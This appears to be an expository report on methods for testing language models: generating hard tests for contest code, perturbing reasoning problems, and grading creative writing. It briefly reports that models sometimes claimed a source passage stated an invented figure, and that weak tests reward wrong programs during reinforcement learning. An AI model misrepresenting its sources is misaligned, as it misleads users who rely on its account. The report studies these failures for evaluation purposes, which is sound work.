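A program can give the right answer every time and still be useless because it takes too long. Small tests can't detect this. He et al. give the example of a contest problem about a cafeteria that sells main dishes and side dishes but won't serve certain pairs together. The program has to find the most expensive meal the cafeteria will serve.

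AceCoder, an earlier test-writing method, produced 16 tests for this problem, none with more than five main dishes or five sides. A program that tries every pair checks at most 25 meals and passes. But the problem allows 100,000 of each, and ten billion pairs are far too many to check within the time limit. The alternative from He and colleagues adds an input of that size. This test doesn't need a known answer, because a program passes it by printing anything in time, and the smaller tests check whether its answers are right. AceCoder had a model write each input together with its answer, which is probably why the model stuck to cases small enough to work out. Across 165 problems, AceCoder's tests accepted 32.49% of wrong programs, and the alternative's tests accepted 17.67%.

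Sometimes a big input must also have a particular structure to expose a slow program. Another problem gives the heights of a row of squares and asks for the longest walk to the right that never goes uphill. A slow program might start a new walk from every square. On 100,000 random heights, most walks end after a step or two, so the program finishes quickly. If the heights fall steadily, every walk continues to the end of the row, and the program takes about five billion steps. A program of this kind passed the random tests written by He and colleagues but failed their test with a descending row.

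HARDTESTGEN finds such inputs by having a model describe several flawed solutions to a problem and then write generators for inputs that would make them fail. He et al. measured how much adding these inputs to simpler tests improves *precision*, the share of passing programs that are correct. For programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model, precision averaged 42.4% with inputs that a model had written out directly. Adding randomly generated inputs, some of them sorted by the kind of answer they should produce, raised it to 64.7%, and then adding the inputs aimed at flawed solutions raised it to 79.2%.

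For programs that people had written, the last step raised precision only from 76.8% to 79.1%. He and colleagues attribute this to models writing correct but slow programs more often than people do. Time-outs accounted for 30.0% of the models' wrong programs and 14.9% of the human ones. Tests that work well on human submissions may therefore be too lenient for models.

Tests with large inputs can reject a correct program if it narrowly misses the time limit on a slower machine. On one problem about road networks, HARDTESTGEN's tests caught all three slow programs but also rejected the only correct one.

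### Testing the tests

Precision depends on who wrote the programs as well as on the tests. If tests accept every correct program and 10% of wrong ones, about 91% of passing programs are correct when half the submissions are correct, but only about 17% are when 2% of submissions are correct. This helps to explain why, on the hardest problems, the same HARDTESTGEN tests had a precision of 55.9% for the small model's programs and 82.4% for GPT-4o's. False pass rates are less sensitive to the share of correct submissions, though they still depend on which mistakes the wrong programs contain.

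Yang, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?*, held the wrong programs fixed and compared the test writers. Their benchmark, TestCase-Eval, has 500 contest problems from 2024 with 200 incorrect human submissions for each, or 100,000 in all. In the first task, a model sees only the problem and writes $N$ inputs. If $F(t_i)$ is the set of wrong programs that input $t_i$ catches, and $F_{\text{total}}$ is the full set, the score is

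$$\text{Cov@}N = \frac{\left|\bigcup_{i=1}^{N} F(t_i)\right|}{\left|F_{\text{total}}\right|}.$$

Because scoring uses the union, a second input adds nothing to the score by catching a program that the first already caught. In the other task, the model gets one wrong program and one attempt to write an input that makes it fail.

Qwen3-32B did best of 19 models on both tasks. With 20 inputs it caught 95.7% of the wrong programs, close to the 97.2% that two experienced contest programmers caught on a sample of 20 problems. When it had to break a particular program, it succeeded only 43.8% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the programmers. It broke 52.2% of programs that gave wrong answers but 21.2% of those that were too slow.

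The high score on the first task may owe a lot to easy targets. If 150 of the 200 wrong programs make the same obvious mistake, a single input can catch 75% of them. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, try to remove this repetition. They record the results in a grid with a row for each wrong program and a column for each official test, and write 1 where the program fails the test. Here is a small case:

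| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Program B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Program C | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Program B's row is the sum of the other two, so it adds no independent pattern. The *rank* of the grid, meaning the largest number of rows in which none is a combination of the others, is 2. Any two of these programs form a minimal set. Luo and colleagues look for the set with the least overlap, here A and C, because they fail no test in common. Finding the best set in a large grid is impractical, so they start from random sets and swap programs in and out until they find no further improvement.

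Filtering, which included dropping programs that failed more than 80% of the tests, left 9,347 wrong programs for 877 problems, less than 2% of the original submissions. The best test-writing methods caught only about 60% of these wrong programs.

The rank counts patterns of failure, which may not match the number of mistakes. Suppose one mistake makes a program fail tests 1 and 2, and another makes it fail tests 2 and 3. A program with both mistakes fails all three tests. Its row is not a combination of the other two, so the grid has a rank of 3 although there are only two mistakes. Luo and colleagues also kept only programs that gave wrong answers, so their benchmark doesn't measure how well tests catch slow programs.

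Another way to improve a test set is to add tests that catch the wrong programs it currently accepts. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that reads such a program, runs small experiments on it and writes an input to break it. A known correct solution supplies the expected output. Using DeepSeek V3.2, the agent broke 64.8% of its targets with extended reasoning and 23.8% without it.

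Shi and colleagues added the successful inputs to the CodeContests+ tests for 2,000 problems. The share of wrong programs that the tests rejected rose from 85.7% to 96.3% on problems with one correct output, and from 84.0% to 96.1% on problems with several. Some of that rise is expected because the agent had aimed its inputs at wrong programs that the old tests accepted.

The models' own scores changed much less when Shi and colleagues used the harder tests. DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 83.3% to 81.6%, and Qwen3-32B without extended reasoning fell from 51.0% to 47.5%. Gemini 3.0 Flash led GPT-5 Mini by 78.6% to 78.4% on the original tests but trailed it by 76.5% to 76.7% on the harder ones. Shi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that GPT-5 Mini is more robust, but gaps of 0.2 points are too small to support that.

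False passes can also harm reinforcement learning by rewarding a model for wrong programs. He et al. trained two copies of a small model on the same set of about 5,000 problems, using different tests for each copy. On 105 new problems, the copy trained with HARDTESTGEN's tests solved 64.8% within ten attempts. The copy trained with weaker tests from an older dataset solved 57.1%, barely more than the model's 56.2% before training.

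### What contest problems leave out

Contest problems suit this research because they come with precise rules, known correct solutions and a large archive of wrong ones. A contest program reads an input, prints an output and stops. In most software work, however, the model changes part of an existing codebase, other code depends on the result, and the request may leave out many details.

Suppose the interval function belongs to a calendar application, and the model's version sorts the caller's list in place before merging. It passes all eight tests in the table above because they check only what the function returns. But if the application also uses that list to show bookings in the order people made them, that order is now lost. To catch this, a test has to compare the list before and after the call. The grader should also rerun the project's existing tests, in case the change broke something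 elsewhere.

Expected results are also harder to establish. He and colleagues ran up to eight human solutions on every input and relied on agreement between them. A task in a real codebase often has only one accepted solution, and tests built around it may require a function name or an error message that wasn't in the request. Those tests would reject other correct solutions.

Shi and colleagues suggest extending their approach to SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects, but their experiments cover only contest problems. The error rates for AutoCode, CodeContests+ and HARDTESTGEN also cover only contest problems, and there is no good reason to assume they hold for whole codebases.

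Running the tests on the writer's own solution and on the unchanged code, as *ExpertCrowd-SWE* requires, won't show whether a half-finished repair would also pass. A writer who has no archive of wrong submissions to test can create some. AutoCode does this for contest problems in which the program exchanges messages with the grader. A model plants small faults in a correct solution, such as changing "less than" to "less than or equal to", and the system favours the grader that rejects the most faulty copies while still accepting the original. The writer of a codebase task could break their own solution in ten plausible ways, run the hidden tests on each version, and add a test to catch each one that passes.

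## Writing reasoning problems that change one thing at a time

A grader can run a program on dozens of hidden inputs, but a reasoning problem usually has a single answer, and a model may get it right just by remembering a similar problem. One way to check is to take a problem that the model solves, change one thing and ask again. Five edits are common:

| Edit | Original | Edited version | Correct answers | What it tests |
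|---|---|---|---|---|
| New numbers | Alice has 5 apples and gives 2 to Bob. How many remain? | Maya has 83 apples and gives 47 to Tom. How many remain? | 3, then 36 | Whether the model can redo the calculation |
| Irrelevant passage | A firm can sell *Q* units at 20 − *Q* dollars each. Each unit costs $4 to make. How many units maximise its profit? | Add: "Last year the firm spent $30 on a machine that it can't resell." | 8 both times | Whether the model can ignore what it doesn't need |
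| Removed premise | Jones sells 14 mugs for $3 each. How much money does he take in? | Jones sells 14 mugs. How much money does he take in? | $42, then "the price is missing" | Whether the model notices the gap |
| Trick taken out | A basket holds six eggs. Six people each take one. How can there still be an egg in the basket? | A basket holds six eggs. Five people each take one. How can there still be an egg in the basket? | The last person took the basket with the egg in it; then, only five eggs were taken | Whether the model answers this question or the familiar one |
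| Emotional wording | Elvis drives west for 5 hours and then east for 8 hours at 18 mph. How far is he from home? | Ugh, Elvis had to drive west for a disgusting 5 hours and then east for a revolting 8, at a pathetic 18 mph. How far is he from home? | 54 miles both times | Whether tone affects the calculation |

The examples about apples, eggs and Elvis are shortened from the experiments below. It is hard to change only one thing, because new numbers can make a problem harder and an added sentence always makes it longer.

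### New numbers and a new answer key

Mirzadeh and colleagues made this kind of edit well known with GSM-Symbolic (2024). They wrote 100 templates by hand from GSM8K, a 2021 collection of grade-school word problems, and filled them with new names and numbers. *TEMPER* (Dokme, Reichman and Heck, 2026) reports resulting losses of 0 to 8%, with GPT-4o losing 0.3%.

Those results are now out of date. In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) made two new versions of each of 1,319 GSM8K problems and gave them to 16 models from 2025. Average accuracy was 94.9% on the originals and 95.2% on the new versions.

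New numbers need new answers, and VeRA gets them by having a model turn each problem into a small set of programs. The snail puzzle from earlier shows how this works:

- The *template* is the text of the puzzle, with blanks for the depth of the well, the daily climb and the nightly slide.
- The *generator* fills the blanks with legal values. It should also discard values for which the exception on the first night makes no difference. In a 4-metre well, for example, a snail that climbs 3 metres and slides back 2 gets out on day 2 either way.
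- The *answer program* follows the snail day by day and reports when it reaches the top.

The programs have to run without errors, and another model checks the finished question for contradictions and ambiguity. The answer program must also give the known answer for the original numbers. This last check catches many mistakes but not all. For the ordinary snail puzzle, a program could subtract the daily climb from the depth and add one, which gives the right answer, day 8. If the snail climbs 4 metres and slides back 2, the same program gives day 7, but the snail gets out on day 4.

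Cheng and colleagues therefore had six auditors with scientific or technical PhDs solve 220 competition-level problems without seeing the code. The auditors accepted all 220. However, 11 of these only restated the original problems, because no set of programs for them had passed the checks within 20 attempts.

VeRA can also make a problem harder by changing the calculation, for example by having Alice buy more apples afterwards. There is then no known answer to compare with, so a model acts as judge. It sees the program's answer twice and a slightly altered answer three times, in shuffled order, and judges each one correct or incorrect. The problem passes if at least four of the five verdicts are right. A judge that accepts everything gets two right and one that rejects everything gets three, so neither can pass a problem. A judge that guesses at random would still pass about 19% of problems.

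On 50 problems that people had also judged, this rule accepted one problem it should have rejected and rejected three it should have accepted. Requiring all five verdicts to be right led to no false acceptances but 14 false rejections. Cheng and colleagues chose the more lenient rule and relied on the auditors to catch what it missed. The first audit passed only 1,733 of 2,299 harder problems, or 75.4%. Some of the others could be read in two ways, but the program computed the answer for only one. Repairs brought the total to 2,187. Using GPT-5 both to write the programs and to judge the answers may have contributed to the errors, since a model can repeat its own misreading.

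Changing the numbers in problems from AIME, a competition for American high school students, lowered scores. Average accuracy fell from 84.5% to 70.3% on the 2024 problems and from 79.2% to 72.1% on the 2025 ones. On Beyond-AIME, which is at least as hard but has circulated much less, accuracy fell only from 58.3% to 57.3%. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models were familiar with the AIME problems, and the comparison with Beyond-AIME makes this plausible.

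The new numbers may also have made some problems harder. One AIME problem colours each corner of an octagon red or blue at random and asks for the chance that some rotation moves every blue corner to where a red one was. The solver has to consider cases with up to four blue corners, but the new version has twelve corners, which raises the limit to six. Gemini 3 Pro solved the octagon problem but went wrong on the twelve-sided version in the case with five blue corners.

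The test used only 30 AIME problems from each year, and all 16 models answered the same new versions. If a few of those versions happened to be harder, every model's score would fall. The paper's margins of error don't account for this, because they reflect differences between models, not between problems. When two other models wrote the new versions, scores on the 2024 problems again fell about twice as much as scores on the 2025 ones, so the gap is unlikely to come from one unusual set of edits. But changing the numbers may make some problems harder no matter who does it.

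### An economics exam with a red herring

Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave language models a graduate economics exam with and without red herrings, passages that look relevant but aren't needed. The exam has 60 microeconomics problems, each with one verified answer. Akimitsu keeps the problems private so that they don't end up in training data, which is why the table above uses a simpler problem about a firm. The median problem is 226 words long, and the median red herring adds 37.

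Akimitsu also presented each version with and without a request for a complete explanation, making four versions of every problem. Thirty-eight models answered each version five times, giving 45,402 scored responses. A separate model graded almost all of them against the answer key, and a fixed rule marked the rest, which were short answers. A second grader agreed with the first on 97.6% of a sample.

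The models answered 58.7% of the control versions correctly. The red herring lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points (standard error 2.7), a relative drop of about a fifth. Accuracy fell for 37 of the 38 models, by as much as 27.3 points. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4, which gained 0.2 points. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points but didn't noticeably reduce the red herring's effect.

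One might expect models that reason by default, meaning that they produce a separate stream of working before the visible answer, to notice that the passage is irrelevant. They lost nearly as much as the others:

| Kind of model | Number | Control | Red herring | Loss in points | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons by default | 17 | 66.5% | 55.1% | 11.4 | 17% |
| Can reason, but not by default | 16 | 54.9% | 42.1% | 12.8 | 23% |
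| No reasoning mode | 5 | 44.3% | 30.4% | 13.9 | 31% |

The differences in points are small enough that they could be due to chance. Akimitsu concludes that reasoning "confers no protection", but notes that a null result doesn't prove the groups are alike. The last column is less discouraging, since the models that reason by default kept a larger share of the answers they could otherwise get right. All the models ran in their default settings, so the experiment doesn't show whether setting them to reason longer would help. Among the strongest models, the loss ranged from 2 to 23 points.

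The evidence that the models became more confident is weak. In a separate request, Akimitsu asked the models to rate the difficulty of each problem from 1 to 10 without solving it. They rated the red-herring versions 0.18 points easier on average, which could be chance (p = 0.071). A difficulty rating is also not quite the same as confidence in an answer.

The red herring lowered accuracy most on the problems the models rated easiest, by 17.6 points in the easiest quarter compared with 6.1 points in the hardest. Part of the difference arises because a model that never solves a problem can't do worse when the red herring appears. The model never solved the problem in 42.3% of the model-problem pairs in the hardest quarter and 14.2% in the easiest. Leaving these pairs out makes the trend weaker and less certain.

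Akimitsu reports no results for people and no comparison with a harmless passage of the same length. Students usually expect everything in an exam question to matter, so a good red herring might well mislead them too. Still, the loss is a useful update on GSM-Symbolic, which in 2024 found losses of up to 65% from one irrelevant clause in a grade-school problem. The two tests are too different to show how much models have improved, but distraction was clearly still a problem for models from the first half of 2026.

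### Leaving out something the answer needs

*Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) starts with a maths contest of ten problems in which a right answer earns 5 points and a wrong one loses 2. The edited version states only that right answers add points and wrong ones subtract them, then asks how many problems Olivia got right. The response in the paper makes up the point values and gives a number.

When a problem leaves out values needed to solve it, a model could reasonably ask for them, give an answer that depends on a stated assumption, or decline to answer. The grader should accept all three. If the answer key accepts only a refusal, it will fail a model that explains what the answer would be under the usual scoring.

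Multiple choice avoids this difficulty but creates another. *RealFin* (2026) removes a necessary premise from finance questions and makes "None of the above" the correct option. Models often chose a specific option anyway. That is a mistake if the missing premise leaves the answer open, but readers fill some gaps by convention. For example, most people would assume that an unspecified 5% interest rate is annual. Whoever checks the prompt has to make sure no such convention settles the answer.

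*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) shows how much the wording of a question can matter. One problem asked for Jones's total in dollars, but the text before the question didn't give the price of the 14 items. When the question began "Given that Jones was born in Ohio", the model correctly replied that the total couldn't be determined. When it began "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", the model answered $42.

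The paper treats the second response as a failure to question an invented price. But "given that" normally introduces a premise the reader is meant to accept, and most people would probably answer $42 too. More worryingly, the paper also reports that models sometimes wrote that the source passage stated the invented figure, which was false under any reading.

Developers can train models to notice missing premises, apparently without making them worse at ordinary problems. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) trained two families of models this way and tested them on 450 hard but answerable maths problems. The models' scores didn't fall, and rose slightly at several levels of difficulty.

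### Taking the trick out of a riddle

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored far above the 50.7% average on the edited riddles mentioned at the start of this report. It answered 96.0% of the original riddles and 86.0% of the edited ones correctly, beating the human participants on both. The other eight models scored between 34.6% and 57.4% on the edited riddles. Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest gap, with 97.7% on the originals and 34.6% on the edited versions.

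Fascendini and colleagues report that no model used extended reasoning, but Akimitsu lists both Gemini 3.1 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro as reasoning by default. If both did so in this test, that alone doesn't explain the result, because Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 47.0% on the edited riddles.

Fascendini and colleagues also tested whether the models had memorised the originals. They gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. In general, the better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the edited version. This is good evidence that memorisation can interfere with solving edited riddles. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorised as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and still usually detected the change.

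The human participants came from Princeton University's participant pool and wrote their answers with no time limit. The researchers excluded eight responses because the person already knew the riddle, but they kept the models' answers to riddles they had memorised. This makes the comparison on the original riddles rather unfair to people. The edited riddles are a better comparison, and people scored 80.5% on them, so most are clear enough to answer.

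A few are still debatable. In one, the solver must choose between a door to "a room of nothing", an assassin, and a lion that hasn't eaten for three days. The key accepts only the first door, but someone used to riddles might point out that a room of nothing has no air. (In the original, the lion hasn't eaten for three years and is presumably dead.)

### Adding emotion

Dokme and colleagues trained a small model to rewrite maths and science problems in an emotional tone without changing the facts. They made six versions of each of 900 problems, one each for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. They used automatic checks, another model and human reviewers to look for changes in meaning. When the small model Qwen-2.5-3B received the disgusted version of the Elvis problem, it gave the total distance Elvis had driven, 234 miles, instead of his distance from home.

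All 18 models lost accuracy on GSM8K and on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. On a third set, MultiArith, accuracy fell in 33 of 36 combinations of model and instructions. The paper summarises the loss as 2 to 10 points, but the strongest models often lost less. The table gives GSM8K results without an instruction to think step by step. For the last column, a system that never saw the original rewrote the emotional version in a neutral tone.

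| Model | Original | Emotional | Made neutral again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 74.5% | 64.5% | 71.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 80.2% | 73.7% | 78.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.8% | 93.7% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5 | 96.5% | 94.9% | 95.2% |
| o3 | 97.0% | 94.4% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 95.8% | 95.8% |

GPT-5.4, the newest model in the test, lost 1.2 points on GSM8K, 1.0 on MultiArith and 0.3 on ARC-Challenge. Dokme and colleagues acknowledge that these losses are close to the noise. Removing the emotion did not improve the model's GSM8K score, so the loss there may come from the rewriting rather than the emotion. For the two smallest models in the table, removing the emotion recovered most of the loss.

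The researchers controlled well for wording. Neither unemotional paraphrases of similar length nor archaic or bureaucratic versions consistently lowered accuracy. Text with disgusting details but no emotional words did lower it, by about 3.5 points, so the emotional versions may lower accuracy partly by adding vivid details irrelevant to the calculation. People checked that the rewritten problems kept their meaning, but the paper includes no human scores on them.

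### Does failure mean that a model isn't reasoning?

Fascendini and colleagues conclude that current models aren't flexible enough to choose a strategy that suits the problem. Akimitsu presents the red herring as a way to tell whether a model is recalling an answer or working it out. Both rely on a similar argument: if a model solves the original problem but fails an edited version that requires no more reasoning, it can't have reasoned its way to the first answer.

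The middle step needs evidence, because an edit can make a problem harder. The twelve-sided version of the octagon problem clearly takes more work than the original. A red herring gives the solver one more thing to evaluate, even if the rest of the solution stays the same. Human scores on both versions would help show how much harder an edit makes a problem, but of the experiments described here, only the riddle study reports them.

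Those scores also count against the conclusion. People missed half of the original riddles, often because they took them too literally, and nobody infers from this that people can't reason. Song and colleagues list distraction by irrelevant details and sensitivity to framing among the ways models resemble people. They take no position on whether models reason as people do.

Even if the edit adds no difficulty, a failure shows only that something irrelevant affected the answer or that the model missed something relevant. Concluding that the model did no reasoning goes too far. The 16 models still solved 70.3% of the rewritten AIME 2024 problems, and they can't have done that by remembering the original answers. They may have remembered the methods, but applying a known method to new numbers is a large part of what people do in a maths contest.

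A writer can make a narrower claim and test it properly. For the problem about the firm that bought a machine it can't resell, the writer could prepare a third version, with an equally long sentence about the colour of the firm's delivery vans, and give all three to the model several times and to a group of people. If the model fails only when the problem mentions the machine, and people do equally well on all three versions, the writer can report that this sunk cost misleads the model but not people. Further problems, with different sunk costs and other kinds of distraction, would show how far the weakness extends.

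## Writing creative tasks that have no single right answer

A reasoning problem with new numbers has a new answer, and a grader can compare it with the model's. The story about the young dragon who is afraid of flying has no such answer. A reader can check that she never flies, but countless stories would pass that check, and many of them would be bad. The writer of a creative task therefore has to decide what would count as a failure, and the kind of failure determines what the grader needs:

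| Failure | Example in the dragon story | What the grader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Broken constraint | She flies in the last paragraph | One story and the brief |
| Contradiction in the plot | Her brother leaves for the coast at dawn and helps her practise at noon | One story, read closely |
| Cliché | She learns that the courage was inside her all along | One story and a reader's judgment |
| Flat character | Her friends exist only to encourage her | One story and a reader's judgment |
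| Sameness | She rescues a friend from a flood in 45 stories out of 50 | Many stories from the same prompt |

A contradiction in a story isn't always a failure, since the narrator might be lying. *CS4* (Atmakuru, Nainani and colleagues, 2024) points out that a logical flaw might be acceptable in an adventure story but disastrous in a detective story.

### Piling up constraints

Broken constraints are the easiest of these failures to provoke, because the prompt writer can keep adding demands. Atmakuru and colleagues did this systematically, using GPT-4 to produce 39 constraints for each of 50 story instructions in two settings. In the first setting, the instructions were ideas for realistic fiction from a website for authors, and GPT-4 made up the constraints. In the second, each instruction came with a story that a person had written for it, and GPT-4 extracted the constraints from that story.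 If the extraction was accurate, at least one story satisfies all 39 constraints. The made-up constraints may not be satisfiable together, though the researchers told GPT-4 to keep them so.

The researchers then formed nested sets of 7, 15, 23, 31 and 39 constraints for each instruction, which makes 500 prompts (50 × 2 × 5). In early trials, ChatGPT tended to write fantasy, where almost any constraint is easy to meet, so they limited the made-up constraints to realistic fiction. GPT-4 also tended to turn each sentence of the human story into a constraint, which let a model rebuild the story by stringing the constraints together, so the final instructions asked for constraints that span several sentences and don't follow the story's order. To keep the tested models from reproducing memorised stories, the researchers had each one revise a story that GPT-4 had written without seeing the constraints.

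GPT-3.5 judged what share of the constraints each revised story met and how coherent it was. Multiplying the share by the coherence score, scaled to a maximum of 1, gives the story's overall score. These are the results for the constraints taken from human stories:

| Model | Score with 7 constraints | Score with 39 constraints | Drop | Median length (limit about 500 words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
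| Gemma-7B | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 488 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 657 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 513 |
| OLMo-7B, before instruction training | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 531 |
| OLMo-7B, after fine-tuning on examples | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 572 |
| OLMo-7B, after further training on human preferences | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 843 |

These small models are long out of date, but researchers still use the design. Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026) used CS4 as one of their measures of creativity in *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*.

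CS4 measures the share of constraints met, so the drop means that models meet the average constraint less often as the list grows. If a model met each constraint 95% of the time, its share would stay at 95% for any number of constraints, even though the proportion of stories meeting all of them would fall from 70% with 7 constraints to 14% with 39. The later constraints may be harder than the first seven. Because the sets are nested, a tester could check this by following the same seven constraints through all five prompts.

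Atmakuru and colleagues interpret a small drop as a sign of creativity. They argue that a model can answer a vague prompt by reworking a good story from its training data, but few existing stories fit 39 constraints. In the last two rows, training on human preferences raised OLMo's score by 0.16 with 7 constraints and only 0.04 with 39, as one might expect if it mainly taught the model to pick better stories from memory. But a score may also drop because the model loses track of a long list. The researchers acknowledge that their measure mixes creativity with the ability to follow instructions, and they have no human scores to show how much harder the prompts become for people. A small drop can also be misleading by itself. OLMo without preference training has the second-smallest drop in the table because its stories were poor from the start.

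Adding constraints shows which aspects of a model's writing suffer first. Between 7 and 23 constraints, LLaMA-2's stories stayed about as coherent but met 25% fewer of the demands. A model could instead copy every constraint into the text without transitions, which would satisfy the checklist but produce an unnatural story. The most heavily trained OLMo model did not keep to the requested length, and the extra 343 words left it more room to meet the other constraints. A grader who looks only at the checklist would miss both problems. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) therefore scores constraints and writing quality separately. Each constraint earns 0, 0.5 or 1, and the story also gets marks from 1 to 5 for qualities such as structure and originality.

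The prompts also become less natural, since few people would type 39 separate demands for a 500-word story. Atmakuru and colleagues defend the long lists by rightly noting that professional writers have to respect earlier chapters, the rules of an invented world and the wishes of editors, but they admit they don't know how representative their prompts are.

One well-chosen constraint can be enough to test whether a model can avoid the obvious story. Glazer and colleagues used prompts that ask for a story of at most five sentences containing three given words, such as "petrol", "diesel" and "pump", but rule out the obvious story, in which someone fills up a car at a petrol station. For each of 50 sets of words, they also wrote a plain version that asks for a straightforward story and rules nothing out. They used the pairs to study the models' internal workings, but the plain versions would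 also make good control prompts for this kind of test.

### Who decides that a character is flat?

Clichés and flat characters are harder to put on a checklist, but a grader can still ask about them directly. *Art or Artifice?* (2023) developed 14 yes-or-no questions with the help of creative-writing experts. One is "Is the story an original piece of writing without any cliches?" Another is whether every character feels suitably developed, rather than being there just to serve the plot. Ten experts applied the questions to 48 stories and made more than 2,000 judgments, about three for each question on each story.

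*CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports how well those experts agreed on the five questions it reuses (0 is chance, 1 is perfect). Agreement was 0.66 on whether the story offers an original idea, 0.48 on whether the ending feels earned and 0.40 on clichés. The researchers excluded questions if agreement was below 0.4 or if no model judge could stand in for the experts. The question about flat characters isn't among the five, so it must have been excluded for at least one of these reasons.

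A model judge passes the test if it matches the human graders about as well as one of them matches the others, within a set margin. This standard is sensible but easy to meet when the graders disagree. A judge that passes the test on the question about clichés is roughly as good as one more expert, and the experts often disagreed on that question.

Broader questions produce worse results. For *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected 100 short stories by people and 100 by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A group of 115 volunteers and a model judge, Llama-3.3-70B, rated them from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities without knowing who had written what. Here are the averages for four of the qualities:

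| Quality | Volunteers, human stories | Volunteers, model stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, model stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Overall creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

The volunteers saw little difference between the two groups except in elaboration and authenticity, where they preferred the models. The judge gave all 100 model stories full marks for originality and creativity, so a user couldn't tell from its scores which of the five models writes best. On the human stories, the rank correlation between the judge and the volunteers was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for overall creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Seven automatic measures, such as vocabulary variety and how much of the wording already appears on the web, did no better. Most of their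 correlations with the volunteers' ratings were between −0.2 and 0.2.

The human ratings in this comparison are also weak. Each story received only 2.2 ratings on average, so even an excellent judge would correlate imperfectly with the average rating. About 91% of the volunteers were native Italian speakers. They could read every story in English or Italian, but Gemini 3 Pro translated the human stories into Italian, which may have made them sound more like a model's work. The study also tested just one judge. It gives good reason not to trust that judge's scores for creativity, but a stronger model given narrower questions could do better.

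Emotional effect seems especially difficult to grade automatically. *CLIN* (2026) compared several models' ratings of short Persian literary texts with people's ratings, and none of the models matched people well on emotion or attractiveness. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests. Model judges agreed less with the average human rating when people disagreed with each other or when the answers were similar in quality. Some of this drop in agreement is unavoidable, because any judge's correlation with people will fall if the answers differ little in quality. But those comparisons matter most when a tester has to choose between two good models.

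Sometimes readers disagree because they want different things from a story. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), 28 trained writers and three models imitated 50 acclaimed authors in excerpts of 200 to 450 words. The same 28 writers and 131 members of the public then compared excerpts without knowing their source. When the models worked only from a prompt, the writers preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of comparisons, but the public preferred the models' excerpts. After the researchers trained models on each author's complete works, the writers also preferred the models' excerpts, in 62% of comparisons. The writers explained their choices by citing narrative voice, characters' inner lives and specific literary devices, while the public more often mentioned flow and clarity.

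A creative test prompt should therefore specify whose judgment counts. For the bedtime story, a panel of parents may be more useful than a panel of novelists.

### The same story every time

A competent reader could give one dragon story full marks without knowing that the model writes it the same way for everyone. Suppose one model has the dragon rescue a friend from a flood in nine stories out of ten, and another does so in one out of ten. A single flood story could have come from either model. Running the prompt once on each of 25 models might show that they write similar stories, but not how often any one model repeats a plot.

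Jiang and colleagues took 100 prompts with no single right answer, such as "Write a metaphor about time", from real requests to a chatbot. They ran each prompt 50 times per model, with sampling settings that allowed a fair amount of randomness, and report detailed results for 25 models. They converted every answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were across the 1,225 possible pairs in each set of 50 answers.

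In 79% of the combinations of model and prompt, the average similarity between a model's answers was above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. Most of the 1,250 metaphors about time described it as a river, and a smaller group as a weaver. Two related models wrote the same motto for a social media page, word for word. A sampling method designed to increase variety helped only a little, and 61.2% of pairs were still above 0.8.

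It is hard to judge how bad a similarity of 0.8 is. Jiang and colleagues mention that random pairs of answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but they warn that this isn't a matched comparison. Those pairs mix different prompts, and two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than a metaphor and a motto. Some prompts also leave little room for variety, such as one for a two- or three-sentence description of slim iPhone cases with bold designs. To know whether the models are unusually repetitive, we need people's answers to the same prompts.

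*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compares human and model stories written from the same prompts. The study used 44 prompts from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where amateurs post story ideas and others reply with stories. For each prompt, the researchers chose two human stories posted within 15 minutes of each other, so that neither writer was likely to have copied the other. Ten models each wrote two stories per prompt.

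The researchers compared the stories in threes. One story was the reference, and a grader decided which of the other two had the more similar narrative. Two people judged each of 100 triplets and agreed on 86% of them. For the full set of 53,240 triplets, GPT-5 broke each story down into its themes, actions and outcomes, and software compared the embeddings of these parts. The results matched the human graders' choices 82% of the time.

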